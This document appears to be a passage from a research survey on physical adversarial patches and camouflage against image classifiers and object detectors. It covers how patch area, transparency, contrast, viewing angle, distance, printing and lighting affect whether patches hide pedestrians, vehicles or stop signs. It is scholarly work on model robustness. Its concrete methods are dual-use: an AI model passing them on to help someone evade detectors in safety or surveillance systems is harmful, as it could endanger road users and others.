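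Area is the simplest of these to measure. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) found that covering more of a vehicle made its camouflage significantly more effective against detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) treats area as the attacker's budget and records both area and the detector's confidence throughout the attack.

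Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, looked for a way to enlarge a patch without hiding more of the scene. In their tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, success dropped steeply once the patch's edge was shorter than 30% of the image's edge. Their solution was a semi-transparent patch. It has a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the mask controls how the patch $p$ blends with the image $x$:

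$$x'_{ij} = M_{ij}\,p_{ij} + (1 - M_{ij})\,x_{ij}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the scene as it was, and a value of 1 hides it completely. Fendley and colleagues define the patch's obtrusiveness as the total mask value divided by the area of the mask, which has height $h$ and width $w$:

$$PO(M) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}{hw}$$

The optimiser adjusts the pattern and the mask together, so it can make the patch opaque where that helps most and transparent elsewhere. It minimises the classification loss plus $\gamma \, PO(M)^2$, where $\gamma$ weights the obtrusiveness penalty. The weight starts high, which favours a transparent patch, and falls each time the loss has stayed below a threshold (typically 0.1) for at least five iterations. Fendley and colleagues found this waiting period critical because changing the weight usually made the loss jump.

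They made semi-transparent patches with edges 0.4 to 0.5 times as long as the image's, so each covered 16 to 25% of the image. For each one, they also made a smaller, opaque patch with the same target class and obtrusiveness, then tested both on 512 new images. The larger, semi-transparent patches performed better overall, both for target classes that were easy to produce and for those that were hard.

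The definition of obtrusiveness doesn't quite fit this comparison. It gives every opaque patch a score of exactly 1, whatever its size, so shrinking an opaque patch could never lower its score to that of a semi-transparent one. The comparison makes sense only if both total mask values are divided by the same area, such as that of the whole image. A patch with an edge of 0.45 and a mean mask value of 0.3 covers about 20% of the image but hides only as much as an opaque patch that covers 6%. The opaque patch would have an edge of about 0.25, which is below the point where success fell steeply. Transparency therefore lets the attacker keep the patch large enough to work.

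Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link their measure to human perception. The measure describes how much of the scene the patch hides, and a large, faint patch could still be easier to notice than a small, solid one. They also kept the rotation fixed in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether semi-transparent patches work as well as opaque ones over a wide range of angles. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024) also uses partly transparent patches, but optimises the texture first and the opacity afterwards because, according to the paper, optimising both together can produce conflicting gradients, especially early on, and leave a conspicuous patch.

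Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, measured how a patch's contrast affects its success rate. Shao penalised patches for differing from plain white, which narrowed their range of brightness and made them paler. The patches were 70 pixels wide in images 224 pixels wide, and Shao tested them on a ResNet-50 trained separately from the one used to make them. The table gives the success rates, with a brightness range of 1 meaning an unrestricted patch.

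| Brightness range | Patch unchanged | After slight blur | After random colour errors of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.4% | 47.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.35 | 89.5% | 22.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.24 | 74.2% | 10.1% | 27.3% |

Shao concludes that patches have a lot of redundant brightness, which holds only when nothing disturbs the patch. Removing 65% of the brightness range did not reduce the success of an undisturbed patch, but it cut success under blur by more than half and made colour errors considerably more harmful. Shao's formula for making the patches includes changes of location, rotation and scale but not blur, so the table shows how a more visible patch protects against conditions that the attacker did not simulate. Optimising for blur might have recovered some of the loss.

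A larger area can make up for lower contrast. When Shao enlarged the palest patch from 70 to 112 pixels, so that it covered 25% of the image instead of about 10%, its success rate rose from 74.2% to 88.4% without further optimisation. An attacker can therefore choose between a small, vivid patch and a large, pale one, but tolerating a wider range of transformations still requires more contrast or more area.

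Naturalness is harder to express as a number. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) argues that requiring a natural look leaves the optimiser fewer patterns to choose from and makes the attack harder. Placement can help somewhat. *The Outline of Deception* puts its patches around the edges of traffic signs because drivers look mainly at the number or arrow in the middle and would notice a change there.

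### Do people notice the more robust patterns?

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, asked 28 people with a background in machine learning to compare altered photographs with the originals. The patches covered 14% of the image, with no limit on how much a pixel could change. The method chooses a place that matters to the network but has enough texture to conceal changes, then alters brightness while trying to preserve the base colour. Participants correctly identified the altered photograph in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for comparison patches limited to changes of 16/255 per colour value. A small $\ell_\infty$ budget is evidently a poor guide to what people notice, and a change's location can matter more than its size.

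These patches were also effective, with success rates of at least 99% on four networks using photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The optimisation treats each patch as part of one photograph in one position and doesn't average over viewpoints, so it achieved near-invisibility with about the narrowest distribution possible. When Dutta and Zhang printed patches without adapting the method to physical conditions, the average success rate was 70%. The participants judged digital photographs, so the 4.2% may not hold for the printed patches.

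Some methods produce patterns that look more natural and fool models more often than older attacks. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee et al., 2025) disguises perturbations as rust, dirt and peeling paint on traffic signs. Thirty-two people rated the realism of images from 1 to 5, giving real signs an average of 4.17, the artificial damage 3.66, attacks with laser beams 2.17 and attacks with shadows 1.66. On one of the paper's two sets of signs, the artificial damage fooled eight classifiers in 91.4% of cases on average, compared with 81.4% for shadows and 70.1% for lasers.

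Within this method, however, the trade-off remained. As Irshad and colleagues increased the strength of the damage, the attack succeeded more often but the signs looked less like the originals, by a standard measure of image similarity. They chose a maximum strength that gave about 98% success. Similarly, Dutta and Zhang found that penalizing visible change more heavily made their patches harder to see but slightly less successful. A better method can make an attack both less visible and more successful, but once an attacker has chosen a method, more success still requires a more visible change.

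*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with vehicles. The attack uses an image generator to recolour each vehicle to match either its surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or sky. Participants comparing three methods chose this one as the best match to the surroundings in 53.1% of cases, and as the best match to something typical of the scene in 85.3%. On everyday photographs, matching the surroundings reduced the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 85.6% to 15.0%, while the better of the two older methods reduced it to 61.1%. The attack needed an extra penalty to hold the colours steady, because without it the optimiser shifted them to fool the detector.

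Both studies included physical tests, but neither tested how naturalness changes with the range of conditions. Irshad and colleagues photographed a printed speed-limit sign from several distances and angles, and show examples that the classifier got wrong. Their search for damaging patterns doesn't average over simulated views. Fang and colleagues projected their designs onto 3D-printed models, and acknowledge that their method doesn't model changes of viewpoint. To test the effect of range, researchers could use one method to make patterns for a narrow and a wide range, print both, and ask people which they notice.

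*Adversarial Camouflage* comes closer to real conditions, testing face paint on 20 volunteers in 1,120 photographs. One optimised pattern used chevrons in any colours, and another used stripes in colours close to a preset list. In computer-generated previews, ten face recognition models had a mean accuracy of 26% with the chevrons and 69% with the stripes. On real faces, the figures were 80% and 83%, compared with 95% for a random pattern. The chevrons' advantage therefore almost disappeared when people wore the paint, but because the patterns differed in shape as well as colour, the results don't show how much of that advantage came from colour. The study measured only whether the models recognised the volunteers, and either pattern would be obvious face paint to a passer-by.

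## How does widening the range of rotation, distance or viewing angle change success?

If a patch's size and opacity stay fixed, widening the range usually lowers success in the views where a more specialised patch would have worked best. Fendley and colleagues measured this in 2020 by optimising patches for a narrow range of one transformation and testing them over the full range, because an attacker can choose how to make a patch but not where the camera will be. They attacked ResNet-50 with 100 randomly chosen target classes and tested each patch on 512 images.

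### In-plane rotation

In a rotation experiment by Fendley and colleagues, patches made for a wider range of angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average when tested over the whole circle. The researchers drew each patch's angle from an interval centred on upright, which they widened in steps of 36 degrees. They kept the patch's size fixed and placed it at random positions.

They suggest this happens because EOT computes the loss on rotated copies but always updates the same upright pattern, so regions of the patch that work best at different angles compete, and a wide range forces a compromise between them. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the linear calculation above, in which gradients from dissimilar views partly cancel.

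Three of the same researchers studied a wider set of movements the next year. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, again attacked ResNet-50, this time with 15 target classes: five that had been easy to produce in preliminary tests, five of middling difficulty and five hard ones. They summarised each experiment with a measure called mean attack success over transformations (mAST):

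$$\text{mAST}_\phi = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{1}{\beta - \alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta S_c(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the parameter under test, such as the roll angle, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ends of the test range. $S_c(\phi)$ is the success rate at $\phi$ of the patch for target class $c$, and $C$ is the set of target classes. In practice, each test range was divided into 60 equal intervals, with 320 images for each test position. A mAST of 0.5 could mean that a patch works half the time at every angle, or that it always works at half of the angles and never at the others.

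For roll, the test range was the full circle:

| Roll during optimisation | 0° only | ±45° | ±90° | ±180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest five targets | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Middle five | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Hardest five | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Optimising over the whole circle raised the average tenfold for the easiest targets. The middle group stopped improving at ±90 degrees, and the hardest targets never got above 0.04. Lennon and colleagues write that a wider range brought measurable gains in all their experiments, but this overstates the results for those two groups. The choice of target can matter more than the choice of range. Fendley and colleagues also saw large differences between targets, with "gas mask" among the easiest and "alp" among the hardest, and suspected that the target object's size, deformability or uniformity was responsible.

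EOT doesn't guarantee success outside the simulated range of angles, but patches can still succeed there. An interval of ±45 degrees covers a quarter of the circle, so even perfect success inside it would contribute only 0.25 to the average. The easiest targets averaged 0.49, so at least 0.24 came from the other three quarters. This means an average success rate of at least 32% at angles that the optimisation never included. Patches optimised only in the upright position tolerated much less rotation. Their average of 0.08 is equivalent to perfect success within about 14 degrees of upright and none beyond.

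### Average success and peak success

Lennon and colleagues contrast their finding, that a larger range generally helps, with the earlier study, but the two studies agree on roll. In the middle group, patches optimised without rotation succeeded almost every time when upright and failed as soon as they were rotated. Patches optimised over the full circle mostly succeeded 40 to 80% of the time, whatever the angle. The wider range therefore greatly reduced success in the upright position but raised mAST, which averages over the circle, from 0.06 to 0.49.

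Which of these matters depends on how often each angle occurs in front of the camera. mAST gives every angle in the test range the same weight, which suits some deployments and badly misrepresents others. Suppose that a narrow patch succeeds 95% of the time within 20 degrees of upright and 10% of the time elsewhere, while a wide patch succeeds 65% of the time at any angle. If a share $q$ of the views falls within 20 degrees of upright, the narrow patch's overall success rate is

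$$0.95q + 0.10(1 - q) = 0.10 + 0.85q$$

and the two patches are equally good when $q$ is about 0.65.

| Invented deployment | Views within 20° of upright | Narrow patch | Wide patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a roof, filmed by drones arriving from any direction | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| On a poster, photographed with hand-held phones | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| On a road sign, filmed by passing cars | 98% | 93% | 65% |

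The wide patch would score much higher on mAST but would be a poor choice for the road sign. An attacker who expects mostly upright views and an occasional steep tilt could draw small angles often and large ones rarely, instead of choosing between the two intervals. Both studies drew angles uniformly, so neither tested this.

The attacker's goal also matters. If one wrong classification is enough and the camera will pass through the patch's best angle, a high peak success rate may matter more than a high average. If the error has to persist in every frame, success at the worst angle matters most, and neither the peak nor the average measures that. Lennon and colleagues leave worst-case optimisation to future work.

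### Turning the patch away from the camera

In-plane rotation moves the patch's features around but leaves its area unchanged. Yaw, which turns the patch to the side, also makes it narrower in the picture. Lennon and colleagues tested yaw from −90 to 90 degrees and treat pitch as equivalent:

| Yaw during optimisation | 0° only | ±20° | ±40° | ±60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest five targets | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
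| Middle five | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Hardest five | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The averages for yaw and roll are not directly comparable, because yaw covers half a circle and roll a whole one, but they can be converted to angles. Without any rotation in the optimisation, the easiest targets' average of 0.34 for yaw is equivalent to perfect success within about 31 degrees of a frontal view, compared with 14 degrees for roll. Patches seem to tolerate a moderate turn to the side fairly well even when they were not optimised for it.

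Success dropped steeply at a yaw of about 60 degrees and was zero by 70 degrees in almost every case, even for patches optimised for yaws up to 60 degrees. Lennon and colleagues attribute this to foreshortening. Ignoring perspective, a flat patch at yaw $\psi$ appears about $\cos\psi$ times as wide as it does from the front. It therefore narrows faster at larger angles, keeping 94% of its width at 20 degrees, 77% at 40, 50% at 60, 34% at 70 and 17% at 80.

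Yaw reduces the area a patch covers in the image. At 60 degrees, a square patch covers half its frontal area, the same as a frontal square whose edge is 0.71 times as long. A patch with an edge 40% as long as the image's would then cover as much of the image as a frontal patch with an edge of 28%, which is within the range where Fendley and colleagues found that success falls sharply. The comparison is approximate because foreshortening also squeezes the pattern in one direction, distorting its shapes. In tests by Yuan and Zhang, larger patches generally succeeded more often, but patches of every size became less effective at oblique angles.

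The viewing-angle limit also caps the average. A patch that always worked up to 60 degrees and never beyond would have a mAST of 0.67, so the 0.52 that the easiest targets reached is closer to the practical maximum than it looks. Simulating steeper views is unlikely to help much, because the camera records too little of the pattern at those angles.

In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless optimise over the entire range of viewing angles. They studied patches that a text-to-image model produces from a prompt and that make a detector report a stop sign. They generated 50 patches for each of 15 prompts and inserted each patch digitally at 180 angles. With most prompts, the detector's confidence was highest from the front and fell towards the sides. Adding a phrase such as "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the prompt made the patches worse.

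Their solution was to optimise the numerical representation of a new word, which an attacker can then insert into other prompts. For an angle $\theta$ between −90 and 90 degrees, the loss is

$$\lambda \max\big(y - \mathrm{Det}(I_\theta),\, 0\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Det}(I_\theta)$ is YOLOv5's confidence that the image contains a stop sign, $y$ is the threshold for detection and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. Once a view has passed the threshold, raising its confidence further no longer lowers the loss, so the optimiser has no reason to improve the frontal view at the expense of the sides. This should reduce the conflict between peak and average, at least for a detector, where passing the threshold is all that counts.

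Ji and colleagues report that attack effectiveness across angles rose, in relative terms, by about 59% in digital tests and 82% in physical ones. A third of the angles drawn uniformly from their range lie beyond 60 degrees, where there may be little to gain. The baseline was not optimised over angles, so the comparison doesn't show whether a range of ±60 degrees would have worked as well.

### Hiding an object and making one appear

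Steep angles and long distances do not always make an attack less successful. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) compares two attacks on YOLOv3, using videos taken 5 to 25 metres away at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The hiding attack puts stickers on a real stop sign so that the detector misses it. The appearing attack uses a poster, 60 centimetres square, that the detector mistakes for a stop sign.

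The hiding attack succeeded more often from the side (83% of frames at 60 degrees, compared with 60% at 0 degrees) and from farther away (89% at 20 to 25 metres, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 metres). The appearing attack instead became less reliable at longer distances and wider angles. On a cloudy day, it succeeded in over 98% of frames at all four angles within 10 metres.

An appearing attack needs the detector to pick up the pattern's features, and distance and foreshortening remove them. A hiding attack only has to keep the detector's confidence in the real sign below a threshold, and a distant or slanted sign already gives the detector less detail. *Seeing isn't Believing* attributes the good results at wide angles to the attack itself, because YOLOv3 detected an unaltered sign about as often from the side as from the front. That comparison may miss part of the effect of viewing angle,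 because a sign detected with a confidence of 0.6 counts the same as one detected with 0.95 but is probably much easier to hide.

The targeted patches in the ResNet-50 studies resemble the appearing attack because both must make the model recognise something. The poster's success at 60 degrees is therefore a reason not to treat 60 degrees as a universal limit. Within 10 metres, the poster may have filled enough pixels to work even when the viewing angle halved its apparent width. But the tests stopped at 60 degrees, so a sharp drop in success at 70 degrees would be consistent with both sets of results.

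### Distance

Widening the range of distances gave the most consistent gains in the experiments by Lennon and colleagues. They tested over a range of 10 distance units, which they call metres only for convenience:

| Distance during optimisation | 7 only | 6 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest five targets | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Middle five | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
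| Hardest five | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

All three groups improved at every step. But even within the simulated range, patches worked better close up than far away. Lennon and colleagues point out that a nearby patch shows more detail, takes up more of the image and is more likely to cover the object the network should have recognised. Widening the simulated range can't give a distant patch these advantages.

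Fendley and colleagues asked whether an attacker who can't cover both large and small patches should prepare for large or small ones. They ran one series with the largest size fixed and the smallest varied, and another with the reverse. Patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work at small sizes than patches optimised at small sizes were to work at large ones. They think that because a large patch fills more pixels, the optimiser relies less on any single pixel and so finds shapes that still work when shrunk. Success still differed a lot between large and small patches, whichever way they were made.

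As a patch shrinks in the picture, it loses fine detail first. Suppose a patch is 200 pixels wide from 4 metres away and 20 pixels wide from 40 metres. Stripes that were 4 pixels wide shrink to 0.4 pixels, so each camera pixel averages more than two of them and they blur into a nearly uniform colour. Stripes that were 40 pixels wide are still 4 pixels wide and remain visible. The gradient from the distant view therefore contains almost no information about the fine stripes, while both views contribute information about the coarse ones. Extending the range to greater distances makes the average over views depend more on coarse patterns.

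Coarse patterns aren't enough if near and far views need different ones. In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this conflict when they tried to hide people from YOLOv5 at distances from 4 to 40 metres. They optimised two patterns with the same settings but different starting points. One worked better at short distances and the other at long distances, and their average success rates in digital tests were only 56% and 43%.

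Reserving coarse patterns for long distances and fine ones for short distances reduced the conflict between the two. The optimisation has two stages. The first uses more distant images to set the overall pattern. The second uses more nearby images and penalises changes to the blurred version of the patch, so that mainly the fine texture can change. Nearby views also use smaller crops of the pattern, which makes it harder for them to alter the overall design. Average success was 66% with the two stages alone and 73% with the smaller crops as well.

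*Seeing isn't Believing* divides the patch by area instead. Each step updates the whole patch when it looks small in the picture, but only the centre when it looks large. The detector has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects, and the aim is for it to detect a small pattern in the middle of the large one when the camera is close.

Widening the ranges of other transformations lowered success in one test. Cheng and colleagues took an older method for making adversarial T-shirts and multiplied its ranges of colour change and noise by 3 and then by 10. Average success in physical tests fell from 22% with the original ranges to 10% with the 3-fold ranges and 8% with the 10-fold ranges.

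### Superpixel patches

An attacker can also require the pattern to be coarse. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) builds patches from superpixels, groups of nearby pixels with similar colours. At each step, a clustering algorithm divides the patch into superpixels and gives every pixel the average colour of its group. The attack then applies the usual random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise.

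Let $C$ be the list of pixel colours. The matrix $A$ has one row per pixel and one column per superpixel, with a 1 where the pixel belongs to the superpixel and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ contains one divided by the size of each superpixel. The clustered patch is then

$$\hat{C} = A\,\Gamma A^{\top} C$$

If the groups stay fixed during a step, the gradient passes back through the same matrix. Each pixel receives the average gradient of its superpixel, so any parts of the gradient that would create contrast within a superpixel cancel out. The boundaries can still move between steps because the algorithm regroups the pixels as the colours change.

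Bagley and colleagues tried between 500 and 4,000 superpixels in attacks meant to hide people from YOLOv2. Patches with fewer than 1,000 worked poorly, so a patch can evidently be too coarse as well as too fine. Results improved sharply at around 1,000 and then levelled off. A thousand superpixels of equal size would form a grid of about 32 by 32.

The table gives YOLOv2's average precision in digital tests, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an older patch made with a penalty on colours that are hard to print.

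| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No patch | 100% |
| Random pattern | 92.23% |
| AdvPatch without the printing penalty | 44.60% |
| Patch clustered only after optimisation | 30.64% |
| AdvPatch | 24.97% |
| 4,000 superpixels | 22.23% |
| 3,600 superpixels | 16.28% |

The size of the gain depends on the comparison. The weaker superpixel patch beats AdvPatch by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance variation between optimisation runs, since the two superpixel patches differ only in their number of superpixels and their results are 6 points apart. But neither superpixel patch used the printing penalty, and compared with AdvPatch without that penalty, they reduced average precision by a further 22 and 28 points. Clustering a finished patch gave no benefit, which suggests that the superpixels have to be part of the optimisation from the start.

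In physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, at distances of 2 to 9 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. The superpixel patches were usually more effective than AdvPatch, but the results were erratic, and all the optimised patches tended to weaken with distance. In digital tests on YOLOv5s, AdvPatch was more effective, reducing average precision to 33.25%, compared with 37.73% and 44.20% for the superpixel patches. The experiments did not vary the range of scales used in the optimisation, so they support using coarse patterns in general but do not measure how much more these patterns help when the range is wide.

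### Position and combined movements

Position in the image turned out to be more forgiving than rotation. Fendley and colleagues compared random positions with the most and least salient ones, meaning the places where the pixels have the most or least influence on the network's score for the correct class. These are the mean success rates for 15 target classes of middling difficulty:

| Position during optimisation | Tested at most salient | Tested at random | Tested at least salient |
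|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Patches optimised at random positions did at least as well in all three tests as those optimised at the most salient ones. Fendley and colleagues conclude that attackers can skip the saliency calculation and use random positions with little loss. The loss was larger in the least salient positions, where patches optimised for those positions succeeded 88.5% of the time and patches optimised at random positions 76.7%. For the 15 hardest targets, the figures were 49.7% and 23.8%. An attacker who knows that the patch will appear in one of the least salient positions would therefore benefit from optimising it for them.

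In real use, a camera's distance and angles usually vary at the same time. Lennon and colleagues widened the roll and yaw ranges together in four steps, from no rotation to ±180 degrees of roll with ±60 degrees of yaw, and tested the patches on a grid of both angles. The results along each axis closely matched those from the separate experiments, which suggests that roll and yaw interact very little. They did not pair a wide range of one with a narrow range of the other, and they kept the distance at 7 units throughout. Distance and yaw both reduce the number of pixels that show the patch, so a patch that works at 50 degrees from nearby may cover too few pixels to work at the same angle from twice as far away. These results are therefore weak evidence about combinations that include distance.

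Yuan and Zhang varied the strength of the whole distribution in targeted attacks across 59 scenes. They optimised each patch from one view of an everyday object, placed it in a 3D reconstruction of the scene and rendered the result from other positions.

| Setting | In-plane rotation | Scale | Samples per step | Success away from the original view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No EOT | none | none | none | almost none |
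| Weak | ±5° | 0.95 to 1.05 | 4 | slightly better |
| Strong | ±20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | 8 | much better |
| Very strong | ±30° | 0.6 to 1.4 | 16 | similar to strong |

They interpret this as a threshold: the range has to be wide enough to match the changes in the scene, and widening it further brings no consistent benefit. Geometric changes alone gave almost the same tolerance to viewing angle as the full set, but adding blur, noise and reduced resolution made the patches work over a wider range of distances, which fits the loss of fine detail in distant views. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the range, though, because the stronger settings also used more samples per step and larger changes in colour and brightness. The very strong setting used twice as many samples as the strong one, which should have helped it, so the extra samples may have hidden some harm from the wider range.

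## Why do attacks fail under real light, colour and cameras?

Simulators handle rotation and distance fairly well, so when a patch fails at an unusual angle, the attacker has often chosen too narrow a range of angles. Ink, lamps and cameras are harder to simulate because they can change a pattern in ways that the usual brightness and colour filters can't reproduce at any setting.

### Range mismatch and family mismatch

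A range mismatch occurs when the attacker simulates the right kind of change but leaves out values that occur in real images, such as a rotation of 40 degrees when the simulated range ends at 20. A family mismatch occurs when no setting of the simulated transformations can produce the real image. For example, glare on glossy paper whitens only part of the pattern, whereas a brightness multiplier changes every pixel by the same factor.

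Widening the simulator's ranges can fix a mismatch only when the real conditions correspond to settings outside the current ranges. Suppose the simulator turns a pattern $x$ into an image $t_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its settings. A wider range adds new values of $\theta$ but doesn't change the transformation $t$. If no value of $\theta$ can reproduce the real photograph, for example because the simulator can't add glare, the attacker needs a new transformation that can. A wider range might still help by accident, for instance by pushing the optimiser towards bold shapes that also survive glare. It can also weaken the attack, as it did when Cheng and colleagues multiplied the colour and noise ranges for an adversarial T-shirt.

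There is a limit to how much a mismatch can change the average success rate. Let $s(v)$ be the success rate of a finished patch in view $v$, a number between 0 and 1. Let $p_T$ and $p_D$ be the probability densities of the transformation distribution $T$ and the deployment distribution $D$. Then

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim T}[s(v)]-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim D}[s(v)]\,\Big| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(T,D) \;=\; \tfrac12\int |p_T(v)-p_D(v)|\,dv$$

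The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no views in common. The bound holds because the difference in average success is $\int s(v)\,(p_T(v)-p_D(v))\,dv$. This integral is largest when the patch always succeeds in views that $T$ makes more likely than $D$ does and always fails in the others, and it then equals the total variation distance.

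Suppose a patch succeeds in 95% of views inside the simulated range and 20% outside it, and 40% of the real frames fall outside. Its real success rate is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.65$. If the frames inside the range follow the simulated distribution, the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is 0.4, so the bound guarantees a success rate of only $0.95 - 0.4 = 0.55$. The real rate is higher because the patch still works in some views outside the range.

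Now suppose the attacker widens the range and gets a patch that succeeds in 85% of the views the simulation covers. If the missing 40% of frames were taken at steeper angles, the wider range includes them and success rises to 85%. If they had glare, the new patch may still succeed in only 20% of them, and the average falls to $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.59$.

The probabilities within the range also matter. For the car that films a sign while driving towards it, a uniform distribution over zoom has a total variation distance of 0.38 from the distribution of zoom in the recorded frames. Simulated and real success rates could therefore differ by up to 38 percentage points, even if the transformation family and range are right.

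For photographs, the bound gives almost no assurance. It treats two images as entirely different even if they differ by one shade in one pixel, and since a simulator hardly ever reproduces a photograph exactly, the distance between simulated and real images is close to 1. Athalye and colleagues accept that capturing the true distribution would require modelling all of the physics, so they optimise for an approximation. Their printed turtle still worked in very different lighting, presumably because a network tends to respond similarly to similar images. The bound is useful for counting the conditions that a simulation leaves out, but measuring how much an inexact simulation weakens an attack requires a physical test.

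### Printing

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested digital and printed versions of patches made to hide five objects, including a model car and a stop sign, from YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The detectors' mean confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial printer and photographed from half a metre away. The printed patches lowered confidence less than a quarter as much as the digital ones.

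Biton and colleagues blame inaccurate colours and camera noise. They report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this is weak evidence of inaccurate colour because the measure counts even the smallest difference. By the same measure, two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart differed in 78% of their pixels.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) provide a better measurement in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each printed colour with the one requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a scale of perceived colour difference where 1 is about the smallest difference people notice. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average.

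Athalye and colleagues treat printing error as random, multiplying and shifting each colour channel by random amounts. They prefer this to an earlier approach, which used a fixed map from digital to printed colours, because the colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next. But a printer can also have a systematic error, such as making every colour paler. Random sampling imitates that error only when all three channels get a low multiplier and a positive shift at once, which rarely happens with independent draws. Most of the samples used in the optimisation therefore contain colour errors that such a printer doesn't make. *TRAP* (2026) instead trains a small network on photographs of a printed colour board to predict how each colour will come out.

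An attacker can also restrict the optimiser to colours that the printer can produce. Shrestha and colleagues made two sets of patches using settings that differed only in the permitted colours. One set used evenly spaced digital colours, and the other used colours measured from the chart. They compared the sets in simulation, counting only success beyond that of an unoptimised design of the same size.

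The restriction raised the success rate by 12 percentage points on DeepLabv3 and 4 points on SegFormer-B0, two networks that label every pixel. It lowered the rate on CLIPSeg, which locates whatever a text prompt describes, and on two of four detectors, although neither set of colours had much effect on any detector. Shrestha and colleagues found that neither the number nor the vividness of the colours explained these results. Sets of colours that matched in number, lightness and vividness but had different hues gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%.

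In this comparison, the unrestricted patch kept colours that a printer would have changed. Half of them were at least 8 units away from anything the printer could produce, so the simulation probably overstates that patch's success rate. The physical test can't confirm this. None of the printed decals fooled a model when Shrestha and colleagues photographed them on die-cast vehicles, but there were so few trials that the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%.

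Biton and colleagues avoided printing by optimising the patch with a projector. At each step, the projector casts the current patch onto the object, a camera photographs it, and the optimiser updates the patch using the photograph. In one of the attacks on YOLOv3, the detector's confidence in the stop sign was 1.00 with a printed patch and 0 with a projected one. For the model car, the corresponding values were 0.96 and 0.16.

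This removes much of the mismatch, since the optimiser works with the real object, light and camera. The comparison with printing is uneven, though, because the projected light spilled beyond the patch and changed the pictures about four times as much as the stickers did, as measured by $\ell_2$. The attacker also has to keep a projector pointed at an object that stays still.

### Coloured light and overexposure

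Once someone has printed a patch, its appearance depends on the light that falls on it. For one colour channel $c$, a camera sensor records roughly

$$I_c = \int L(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

where $L$ is the strength of the light at wavelength $\lambda$, $R$ is the share of it that the surface reflects, and $S_c$ is the sensitivity of that channel. A simulated hue shift instead takes the finished red, green and blue values and moves every colour by the same distance around the colour circle.

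Coloured light and a hue shift can change an image in very different ways. Suppose a blue lamp provides 20% of the usual red light, 30% of the green and all of the blue. A red spot with colour values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.18, 0.03, 0.10), which is nearly black, while a blue spot with values (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) stays bright at (0.02, 0.03, 0.90). A hue shift would change both colours and leave them equally bright, so the lamp is a family mismatch for an attacker who simulates only hue shifts. Athalye and colleagues multiply each channel separately, as the lamp does, but their multipliers for colour error only go down to 0.7, so the lamp is closer to a range mismatch for their distribution.

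Even separate multipliers can't reproduce every colour change. Two inks may look identical in daylight but different under a lamp, because they reflect different wavelengths that happen to give the same three colour values in daylight. A filter that uses only those values must produce the same output for both inks.

Light also interacts with the shape and finish of a surface. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated 3D scenes, criticises the usual practice of pasting a patch onto a finished image, because the patch doesn't respond to the scene's lighting. Patches made this way can fail even in a photorealistic simulation.

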